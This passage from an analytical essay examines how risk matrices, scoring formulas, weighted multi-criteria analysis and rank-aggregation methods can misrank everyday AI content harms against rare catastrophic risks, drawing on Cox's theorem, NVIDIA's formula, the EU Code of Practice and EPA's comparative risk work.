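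The experiments are limited because reading a few headlines is not like years of news coverage, and people can say they care about two problems while a legislature has time for only one. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments are strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which fear of one thing pushes out fear of another, but they provide little evidence about how a company divides its staff and computers.

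The evidence on companies is thinner and mixed. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics). It gave no comparable figure for testing everyday content, but a month later it added dedicated tests for users under 18. The August model scored 0.808 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the June version of its predecessor. Some work addresses both everyday and catastrophic harms, since training a model to resist jailbreaks can help against requests about violence as well as biological weapons.

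OpenAI evidently kept working on everyday harms as its concern about cyberattacks grew, but it might have done more about them without the cyber work. To tell, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing time OpenAI devotes to each risk over several years.

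## What a grid of likelihood and severity does to a ranking

Content scores, capability levels and risk ratings are hard to compare because they take different forms. A developer could in principle place hateful messages and chemical attacks on the same chart by using a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. Safety managers in many industries have used such grids for decades, and critics have worked out fairly precisely how the grids affect a ranking.

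### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix divides likelihood into a few bands, such as "unlikely" and "likely", and severity in the same way. Each cell gets a colour, a number or both. In the oil industry, green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must act, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. Experts estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, find its cell and read off the priority.

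The numbers usually come from arithmetic on the bands. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army grid that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. The number in each cell is 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score. An almost certain but marginal event therefore gets 3.2, the same as an unlikely but catastrophic one. Wall found no explanation for the scores or the weights. He argues that they stand in for how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, which the two axes leave out.

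### Three hazards on one grid

Suppose a grid has three likelihood bands, which meet at 1% and 10% a year, and three severity bands, which meet at 10 and 1,000 deaths. The bands are numbered 1 to 3, and a hazard's score is the product of its two band numbers. Here are three invented hazards:

| Hazard | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood band × severity band | Score | Expected deaths per year |
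|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9% | 900 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 81 |
| Y | 11% | 11 | 3 × 2 | 6 | 1.21 |
| Z | 1.1% | 11 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 0.121 |

Y outranks X, although X has 67 times as many expected deaths as Y, so their ranking is reversed. X and Z tie, although X has 669 times as many expected deaths as Z. This is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating.

The scores are also a poor guide to what to fix. Cutting X's chance from 9% to 1.1% would prevent about 71 expected deaths a year but leave its score at 4. A manager judged on scores would instead cut Y's chance from 11% to 9%, which would lower its score from 6 to 4 but prevent only 0.22 expected deaths a year.

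Other grids have these problems too. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also argued that the categories alone are not enough to allocate safety spending well, and that two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

Range compression is worst in a band with no upper limit. JPT describes a grid whose top band starts at a loss of $20 million, so a $20 million loss would get the same severity rating as a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Wolters Kluwer finds a similar problem in an example from the UN's aviation agency, where an accident that kills one or two people is in the same category as one that destroys the aircraft and causes mass casualties.

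A hazard's place on the grid also depends on how finely someone divides the hazards. Suppose a model could help with attacks using any of 20 pathogens, and each attack independently has a 0.6% chance of happening in a year. All 20 fall in the lowest likelihood band if they are listed separately, but a single entry for "a biological attack" would have a combined chance of about 11% and fall in the highest band.

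### What Cox's theorem forces on the colours

Cox asked how someone would have to colour a matrix for the colours to agree, at least roughly, with probability multiplied by harm. He set three conditions, which the blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains with both axes running from 0 to 1:

- *Weak consistency*: every point in a red cell represents a larger risk than every point in a green cell.
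- *Betweenness*: a line along which likelihood and severity both rise can't go from a green cell to a red one without crossing a cell of another colour. A tiny increase in both therefore can't turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one.
- *Consistent colouring*: equal risks get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and the remaining cells get an intermediate colour.

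The difficulty comes from the shape of the cells, whose edges are horizontal or vertical. If likelihood is *y* and severity is *x*, all the points with the same risk *n* lie on the curve *xy* = *n*, which slopes downwards because a more severe harm has to be less likely to carry the same risk. If a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge cuts through both cells, leaving some green points above it and some red points below it. Those green points represent larger risks than those red points, which breaks weak consistency. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge, and any weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

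The bottom row and the left column have a further problem because they start at zero. Every cell in them contains some risks that are close to zero, smaller than some risks in the green corner cell, so none of these cells can be red.

Cox's theorem combines the three conditions. All the cells in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or the second row can be red. With three colours, a three-by-three grid has only one possible colouring:

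| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four grid also has only one colouring that follows these rules, with the four cells in the top right corner red. Many real grids break the rules. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that most of the papers they examined coloured cells inconsistently, for example by marking a cell red when it held less risk than a yellow one.

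Even the correct colouring guarantees little about how risks compare. If the bands are equal thirds, every risk in the red cell is at least 0.44 and every risk in a green cell is at most 0.33, so red risks always outrank green ones. But risks in the central yellow cell range from 0.11 to 0.44, and many of them are smaller than the largest green risks.

The theorem is awkward for AI because it requires green in both the top left corner, where frequent mild harms belong, and the bottom right, where rare catastrophes belong. This is reasonable on Cox's axes, where severity has a maximum and the bands are of similar width, but it makes little sense for harms that range from an insult to the deaths of millions. If a severity axis ran up to 8 billion deaths in three equal bands, an attack that killed a million people would fall in the lowest band, along with an insult. If the top band instead started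 at 1,000 deaths, as in the invented grid, the bottom right cell would contain everything from almost no expected deaths to 80 million, and neither red nor green would be right for the whole cell.

### Frequent mild harms and rare catastrophes

A matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Cox showed this with a two-by-two grid on which the two always add up to the same number. Suppose they add up to 0.75 and the bands meet at 0.5. The grid rates a hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 as low, because both values are below 0.5. Its risk, which is severity times frequency, is 0.14. The grid rates a hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 as medium, because its severity is above 0.5, but its risk is only 0.035.

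Every hazard this grid rates as medium is a smaller risk than every hazard it rates as low. Risk is the product of frequency and severity, which here is largest when the two are about equal, and at that point the grid counts both as low. For these comparisons the grid does worse than random guessing, which would get about half of them right.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the problem on real hazards. They used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections spread by blood transfusion on a grid with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but none was larger than a risk in a higher category. Smaller risks ranked above a larger one only when the researchers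 added hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

That result depends on how severe the researchers judged each disease to be. They gave HIV a severity 1,000 times that of Epstein-Barr virus, an infection found in 90% of donors. With those figures, Epstein-Barr has a risk of 90 and HIV a risk of 0.1. If they had judged HIV a million times as severe, its risk would have been slightly higher than Epstein-Barr's.

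Hateful messages and weapons attacks clearly fit the pattern of negative correlation, but whether a matrix does worse than chance also depends on how quickly severity rises as frequency falls. In the earlier example of 2 million hateful messages and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, the messages were 20 billion times as frequent and the attack was 10 billion times as severe. The messages therefore had only twice the expected harm, so ranking the attack first would be a small error.

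Multiplying band numbers can produce a much larger error. On the invented three-by-three grid, a harm that is certain to happen but kills fewer than 10 people scores 3 × 1 = 3, and so does an attack with a 0.5% yearly chance of killing a million people (1 × 3 = 3). Both rank below hazard Z, which scores 4, although Z has 0.121 expected deaths and the attack has 5,000. This grid underrates the extremes, whereas Cox's overrates them. A matrix could therefore easily mislead when used to compare content harms with catastrophes, but showing that it does worse than chance would require reliable figures for a whole set of AI hazards, which nobody has.

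Everyday harms have an extra disadvantage because the likelihood axis usually stops at something like "frequent". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, so the larger spill gets the higher rating. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. Similarly, a chatbot that produces tens of thousands of harassing replies a day would get the same top likelihood rating as one that produces ten.

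### When the ranking depends on how someone counts

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at how engineers use matrices. They searched a database of petroleum papers and found 527 that mentioned the method. They dropped the 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices and demonstrated one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30.

In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher score meant a more serious risk. The other five counted downwards, so that 1 was the most likely or most severe band. This looks like a matter of taste, but it can change the ranking. Take three invented hazards on a three-by-three grid, with scores multiplied as before:

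| Hazard | Counting up (higher is worse) | Counting down (lower is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Middling on both | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Rare and catastrophic | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

A company that numbers its levels upward would deal with the middling hazard first, and one that numbers them downward would deal with it last, even though the hazards are the same. The numbering therefore changes the rank of everyday and catastrophic harms, the two most debated kinds for an AI developer.

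The researchers also varied the width of the bands. In most of the arrangements they tried, a small change could reorder the risks considerably. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. They sampled only papers from one industry that recommended the method, so the sample can't show how often matrices lead companies to poor decisions. The finding about arbitrary scores applies more widely because it follows from the arithmetic.

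### Logarithmic axes, careful design and triage

A matrix is easiest to defend on technical grounds when its axes are logarithmic and its score is the sum of the two band numbers. Expected harm is likelihood times severity, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So if each band covers values ten times those of the band below, each extra point means roughly ten times the expected harm. This puts known limits on the errors. Two hazards with the same total can differ in expected harm by a factor of up to 100. If their totals differ by one point, the grid can put them in the wrong order, but only when their expected harms differ by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is always right.

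This would help with the invented hazards. With severity bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 deaths, X scores 2 + 3 = 5, Y scores 3 + 2 = 5 and Z scores 2 + 2 = 4. X and Y tie, which isn't ideal, but Y no longer ranks above X. Logarithmic bands also never reach zero, so the bottom row doesn't have to be green, and a rare event can be red if it is bad enough.

Krisper describes a similar method that is already standard among carmakers. It adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales, to determine how strict a component's safety requirements should be. He still thinks people should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, partly because borderline judgments can matter so much. Moving a component from the strictest class to the next one down can halve the development effort.

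Improving a grid's axes doesn't improve the estimates plotted on it. Anthropic's figures for novel weapons imply a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade for ten potential attackers. That range touches four tenfold bands, so a single dot on the grid would hide most of Anthropic's uncertainty. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to set public warning levels from forecasts that give a probability for each level of severity, and a method for evaluating the warnings afterwards. Forecasters who issue many warnings can learn from their mistakes, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes against which to check their estimates.

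Careful design can also prevent some errors. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, advises practitioners to identify the model of risk behind their matrix and use it to map the bands to ratings, though it warns that even experienced users can make mistakes. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from European food safety work, recommends defining each output unambiguously, preferably in numbers, because people can otherwise rate the same hazards very differently.

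A more modest defence is that matrices are for quickly sorting hazards into those that need closer study and those that can wait. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they have many limitations but values them for keeping workshops on track and directing attention to the biggest risks. He adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

This argument is persuasive where someone will soon correct a bad first guess. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a team that wrongly puts one in the lowest likelihood band may never study it or find the mistake. A safer rule would be to study everything in the highest severity band, however unlikely it seems. Developers do roughly this when they choose risks for their safety frameworks mainly by severity.

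### Which AI documents use a matrix or a score

Most of the AI documents that mention likelihood and severity don't combine them in a grid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that safety frameworks often leave implicit how test results translate into likelihood or severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) graded developers on whether they state the risk they will tolerate as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got 0%, and xAI got 50%.

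NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, comes much closer to the methods that Cox criticised. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give its formula for scoring a hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency gets 1 to 4 points, and each of the other factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with more points for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The total runs from 1 to 64. The formula multiplies numbers assigned to verbal categories, as many matrices do, although it has no grid. NVIDIA designed the formula so that engineers could compare different types of risk. Simkin and colleagues consider the relative level more useful than the exact score.

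The formula is poorly suited to comparing everyday and catastrophic harms because it measures severity as duration plus speed of onset, which leaves out how many people a hazard affects. A very unlikely, undetected weapons attack could score 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16, the maximum for the lowest frequency category, whether it killed ten people or ten million. A frequent, short-lived and easily detected burst of hateful content could score 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 1) = 15. Other people might choose different categories for these hazards, but none of the categories covers the number of deaths.

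Counting detectability is more defensible, though Krisper objects to a similar factor in another method, arguing that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. That is true of a chemical attack, which may kill people before anyone can respond, but early detection of sabotage by a model may prevent most of the harm.

NVIDIA's example gives disinformation a score of 49, which safeguards reduce to 5. The scoring table can't produce 49; the nearest possible score is 48 (4 × 4 × 3). The 49 may be only a template placeholder, but it suggests that nobody checked the example against the method.

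NVIDIA separately scores whole models from 1 to 5, based on intended use, capabilities and autonomy. It takes the highest of the three scores instead of multiplying them, and the result determines who must approve the risk assessment. A frontier model gets a 5 and needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it wasn't developing frontier models, so the method probably had little effect on the most capable systems at the time.

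The EU's Code of Practice allows matrices but doesn't require them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express the result as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format, using words or numbers. The chapter includes "moderate" as an example of a score, so Anthropic's "low" would probably count as an acceptable format.

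Another example in the Code is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". A company that reports only that pair avoids many of the problems with matrices, because it hasn't merged the two judgments into one colour or number. Readers can tell that this risk ranks above an unlikely, low-impact one, and that its order against a likely, low-impact one is undecided. The Code's numerical version is more informative, because a probability of 1% to 10% and damage of €10 million to €1 billion would put the expected loss between €100,000 and €100 million.

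The Code asks companies to decide whether a risk is acceptable using tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) places a model in a cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. A company could therefore estimate a risk with a matrix and still base its decision on a capability level.

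Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with OpenAI's later document, similarly separates the two steps. Microsoft considers severity and likelihood when it assesses new risks and decides which scenarios to test. It then rates a model low, medium, high or critical for each risk by comparing the model's capabilities with written thresholds. The ratings come from these thresholds, though they look like the output of a matrix. AI45Lab's page for an updated version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework advertises severity and likelihood scales, which a company could use with or without a grid.

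### What carries over to capability levels and risk ratings

OpenAI's capability levels have no likelihood axis, so Cox's theorem doesn't apply to them. OpenAI also doesn't multiply its levels, so the errors that come from multiplying band numbers don't arise. The levels still can't be compared across domains, because each domain's scale can be relabelled independently.

Range compression does carry over. Two models can both be High in cybersecurity when one has barely reached that threshold and the other has almost reached Critical. The weaker one may be closer in capability to a model just below High than to the other High model. OpenAI's minimum level of severity for tracked risks has a related weakness. It works like a vertical line on a grid, excluding the less severe harms to its left however often they happen.

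Anthropic's risk ratings are closer to a matrix, since they reflect both likelihood and harm, but Anthropic combines the two by judgment instead of using a fixed table. It can therefore recognise that a 0.5% chance of a million deaths is worse than hazard Z, which someone applying the invented grid's scores could not. But nobody outside the company can check how it combined likelihood and harm, whereas critics can find the flaw in a grid, as with NVIDIA's 49.

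The ratings have the same problem with measuring progress. Anthropic could make a "low" risk ten times smaller and still rate it "low". The ratings also can't be added up. According to an international standard on risk assessment quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, a matrix can't show how many low risks amount to a medium one. Anthropic rates known and novel weapons separately, and both were "low" in August 2026. The risk from both together would have been larger than either, but the two ratings don't show whether it would still have been "low".

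## Ranking with explicit criteria and weights

Adding up unlike harms requires deciding how much each kind counts. A company that combines harms by judgment makes this decision too, but outsiders can't see it. Multi-criteria analysis is a family of methods for making the decision openly. Analysts list criteria for what makes one outcome worse than another, score every outcome on each criterion, and give each criterion a weight. The method can't supply the values behind the weights, but it lets readers see which values lead to which ranking.

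### From criteria to a total

The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for civil servants, describes a method with eight steps. Analysts work out what the decision is for, identify the options, choose criteria, score the options, weight the criteria, combine the scores and weights, examine the results, and test how much those results depend on the inputs. When analysts rank risks, the risks take the place of the options.

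Suppose a developer compares three scenarios, one each of offensive content, weapons uplift and autonomous misbehaviour. It chooses three criteria: deaths, the number of people affected in any way, and how hard the harm is to reverse. On each criterion, 0 means none, the worst of the three scenarios scores 100, and the others are scored in proportion. A score of 100 stands for 1 million deaths on the first criterion and 100 million people affected on the second. All the figures are invented.

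| | Deaths | People affected | Irreversibility | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 0 | 100 | 10 | 23 | 25 |
| Weapons uplift | 100 | 20 | 70 | 75 | 69 |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | 60 | 40 | 100 | 68 | 76 |

The weights are swing weights, which measure the importance of moving from the worst to the best outcome on one criterion, relative to the same move on the others. The developer's staff first decide which of the three moves matters most and give it 100 points. If they choose deaths, they might give 40 points to the move on people affected, judging it 40% as important, and 60 to the move on irreversibility. Dividing the points by their sum of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total for weapons uplift is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 75.

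In the manual's procedure for groups, participants write down their weights before any discussion. Those who gave the highest and lowest weights then explain their reasons, and a few people, often the most senior, decide the final weight.

In a sensitivity test, swapping the weights on deaths and irreversibility puts autonomous misbehaviour first. The two risks tie at 72 points when people affected stays at 0.2 and deaths and irreversibility each get 0.4. If the other two weights are equal, offensive content comes first only when people affected gets more than about 0.56. Staff who disagree about the weights could therefore still agree that offensive content ranks last, and spend their time on whether deaths or irreversibility should count for more.

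The scores need testing as well. In a worked example in the UK government's newer guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), raising one weight from 50% to 60% moves option C ahead of option A, by 83 points to 82.5. But C's score on another criterion is 40 in an earlier table and 80 in the table showing this result. With a score of 40, C would get 75 points and A would stay first under both sets of weights.

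A surprising result may also mean that a criterion is missing. In an example from the 2009 manual, a family is choosing a toaster, and a long-slot model scores highest, with 70 points. But nobody had thought to include size as a criterion, and the family buys the runner-up, with 61 points, because the winner looks too big for their small kitchen.

The totals in the three-risk example leave out likelihood, since each describes the harm if the scenario happens. The manual's formally correct approach is to multiply each outcome's score by its probability. If the offensive content is certain this year and the weapons scenario has a 1 in 100 chance, the results are 23 and 0.75, and offensive content ranks far higher. This calculation requires totals that accurately measure the size of each harm, as well as putting the harms in the right order.

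### A weight depends on the range it covers

The weights set exchange rates between particular amounts of harm, though they look like general statements about what matters. With weights of 0.5 for deaths and 0.2 for people affected, harming 100 million people counts as 40% as bad as killing 1 million, so one death counts the same as 250 people affected. One death is far worse than 250 people reading an insult, but perhaps not as bad as 250 people losing their homes. Ranking offensive content last looks sensible, but its 23 points equal 460,000 deaths on the same scale, and hardly anyone would accept that equivalence.

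If someone stretches the deaths scale so that 100 stands for 10 million deaths, weapons uplift drops from 100 to 10 on that criterion and autonomous misbehaviour drops from 60 to 6. With the weights still at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the totals become 30 for weapons, 41 for autonomous misbehaviour and 23 for offensive content. Autonomous misbehaviour now ranks first, although neither the scenarios nor anyone's values have changed. To restore the original order, the developer would have to make the weight on deaths ten times larger relative to the others, which gives weights of roughly 0.91, 0.04 and 0.05.

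A developer that announced a weight of 50% for deaths would therefore tell the public almost nothing unless it also published the range. The 2024 guidance warns against deriving weights from importance alone, using the example of a family buying a car. They may care most about safety, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it barely helps them choose.

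People find this adjustment hard to make. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that when the range of outcomes varied, people changed their weights less than the theory requires. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. People ignored the range when they rated importance directly. They adjusted more with swing weights and explicit trade-offs, but still too little.

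*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives Fischer's results on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (perfect adjustment). Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78.

The shortfall can change a decision. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is better than the cheapest on fuel economy, performance and style. If the $200 price difference spans the whole scoring scale and the weights don't change, the cheapest car wins by 7 points to 3. With an adjustment of 0.62, it still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9. A full adjustment would put the most expensive car well ahead.

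Monat recommends setting the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the decision maker can imagine, then using ordinary importance weights. This works better for car prices than for AI risks. If the worst imaginable outcome is the death of all 8 billion people, an attack that kills a million scores 0.0125 out of 100 for deaths, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on the other criteria unless deaths received an enormous weight.

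### When adding up is legitimate

The general formula for a weighted total is

*v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *λ*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *λ*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *x*ᵢ is the outcome on criterion *i*, *v*ᵢ turns that outcome into a score, and the weights *λ*ᵢ add up to 1. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain when it is valid, citing the standard 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. With three or more criteria, a formula of this kind can represent someone's preferences if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs someone would make among any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the rest.

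The 2009 manual illustrates the idea with a restaurant meal. Most people can choose a main course without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine depends on what they are eating, so the two choices are not mutually independent.

This kind of independence concerns preferences, so the criteria themselves may still be linked in the world. Cars with better interiors usually cost more, but a buyer can want a nice interior and a low price without either preference affecting the other. The 2024 guidance instead tells analysts to avoid causally linked criteria, which could exclude usable criteria if applied strictly.

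Irreversibility fails the Keeney and Raiffa condition in the three-risk example. People prefer a reversible harm to an irreversible one, but only if there is some harm to reverse. A model permanently deleting one person's shopping list would score 0 for deaths, practically 0 for people affected and 100 for irreversibility. Its total would be 30 points, seven more than a flood of hateful messages that reaches 100 million people. The staff who set the weights would also have struggled with this criterion, because they had to judge how bad permanence is when there is no harm.

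Deaths are also irreversible, so some of the weapons scenario's 70 points for irreversibility probably count deaths a second time. Better criteria might be the number of deaths, the number of people with lasting injuries or losses, and the number with temporary ones. The manual suggests combining criteria that overlap and, if they still aren't independent, multiplying some scores instead of adding them.

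Most analysts score each criterion separately from 0 to 100. This also requires that an improvement on one criterion be worth the same whatever the levels of the others, a condition that Smith and Dyer say many practitioners overlook. They give the example of someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a factor for consumption. Better health, which raises quality, is then worth more in a longer life, so the condition fails.

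With consumption held equal, 25 years at half of full health is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to this person, and two years in perfect health is worth about 1.4. If an analyst scores quality from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years, each on its own scale, and averages the two, the short, healthy life gets 60 points and the long one 54, which is the wrong order. A correct additive formula exists in this case, using logarithms, but an analyst wouldn't find it by asking the usual questions.

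Size and duration of harm plausibly work the same way. Shortening a harm by a year matters more when it affects a million people than when it affects ten, so scoring size and duration separately and adding the scores could misrank AI risks even if everyone agreed on the weights.

### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process is a popular method devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Participants compare items in pairs, on a scale from 1 for "equally important" to 9 for "overwhelmingly more important", and software turns their answers into weights and scores. Most people find the questions easy, but the scale can't always record consistent answers. If A is three times as important as B, and B is five times as important as C, then A should be 15 times as important as C, which is above the scale's maximum of 9.

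In the original version of the method, the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a new option can then reverse the order of two existing ones. The 2009 manual calls this "alarming".

The three risks can illustrate how this happens, with each risk's share of the points on a criterion replacing pairwise comparisons. For deaths, weapons uplift has 100 of the 160 points, or 0.625, and autonomous misbehaviour has 60, or 0.375. In this example, the weights are 0.4 for deaths, 0.2 for people affected and 0.4 for irreversibility. The hypothetical developer then lists chemical and biological weapons separately and gives each the scores that weapons uplift had.

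| | Weapons as one entry | Weapons as two entries |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | 0.431 | 0.288 each |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| Offensive content | 0.147 | 0.127 |

Splitting the weapons entry in two moves autonomous misbehaviour into first place. The second weapons entry raises the total for deaths from 160 points to 260, but the total for people affected only from 160 to 180. Because scores are divided by these totals, each point for deaths loses more of its value than each point for people affected, and weapons uplift depends heavily on its score for deaths. In effect, the range has changed while the weights have stayed the same. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) avoids the problem by linking the weights to how the scores are normalised.

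Saaty had two replies. One, made with Vargas in *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984), was that reversals are acceptable. That is reasonable in some cases. For example, a hat may lose its appeal when someone else at the party is wearing the same one. The argument is much less convincing for risks, because adding a chemical attack to the list doesn't make a biological attack less deadly.

*Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) points to a later version of the method, the "ideal mode", that preserves rank. It divides each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of by the sum. In the three-risk example the highest score is always 100, so weapons uplift and autonomous misbehaviour tie at 72 whether the list has one weapons entry or two. A new risk that scored higher than all the others on some criterion could still change the scale.

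### What Arrow's theorem implies for criteria

Some groups would rather avoid scores and weights, and simply rank the risks on each criterion before combining the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this can't work in general. He was writing about voters, but the mathematics is the same when criteria take their place. With three or more risks, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

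- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- If every criterion places one risk above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two risks depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always decides.

Majority voting across the criteria produces an overall order for some sets of risks but not others. It does in the three-risk example, where autonomous misbehaviour beats each of the others on two of the three criteria, and weapons uplift beats offensive content. With three other risks, P, Q and R, one criterion might order them P, Q, R, another Q, R, P, and the last R, P, Q. P then beats Q on two criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so there is no overall order.

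A developer could drop one of Arrow's conditions, for example by ranking risks by deaths and using the other criteria only to break ties. In Arrow's terms that makes deaths a dictator, though a company could defend it as a policy. A weighted total avoids the theorem by using more information than the order of the risks on each criterion. That information has to include comparisons between criteria, which swing weights provide, because the economist Amartya Sen later showed that knowing the size of the gaps within each criterion isn't enough.

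Another approach is to leave some pairs unranked, as OpenAI's capability levels do when one model is higher in cybersecurity and another in biology. Bernard Roy and his colleagues in France developed "outranking" methods for this in the 1960s. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on criteria that carry enough of the weight and isn't far behind on any single criterion. With the original weights, weapons uplift scores higher than autonomous misbehaviour on deaths (weight 0.5) and lower on the other two criteria (combined weight 0.5). If the developer requires criteria with a total weight of at least 0.6, neither risk outranks the other.

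Weapons uplift scores higher than offensive content on criteria that carry 0.8 of the weight, but it is as far behind as possible on people affected, so a strict limit on such gaps would also stop it from outranking offensive content. The manual describes this kind of limit as somewhat realistic politically, since the people who do worst on one criterion may lobby hard. It still recommends weighted totals for most public decisions because their reasoning is easier to follow.

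### How governments and researchers have ranked unlike risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the best-known attempt. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems, according to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*. They considered cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility and acid rain damage to statues. EPA published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987), with a separate report for each kind of risk. It didn't combine the four into a single ranking, so it didn't have to weigh one kind against another, such as cancers against the loss of a wetland.

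EPA's staff considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites a relatively low one, while the public ranked them the other way round in opinion polls. The staff concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. The *Resources* magazine article *Comparative Risk and the States* adds that some of the biggest problems weren't explicitly part of EPA's legal duties.

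A low rank didn't necessarily mean that EPA was wasting its money, since a problem may be small because an agency spends so much on controlling it. Similarly, if an AI developer rates the weapons risk that remains after safeguards as "low", that may be a reason to keep paying for filters.

A later head of EPA asked the agency's outside advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the ranking with newer data, which led to the board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). Many states ran their own versions of the exercise, and Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* reviews how those projects ranked risks to human health.

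In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001), Florig, Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that in most such rankings the categories varied widely, the materials didn't help people compare risks on all the important attributes, and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or repeatable. Their method gives every participant the same kind of information about each risk, then has people rank the risks both alone and in groups.

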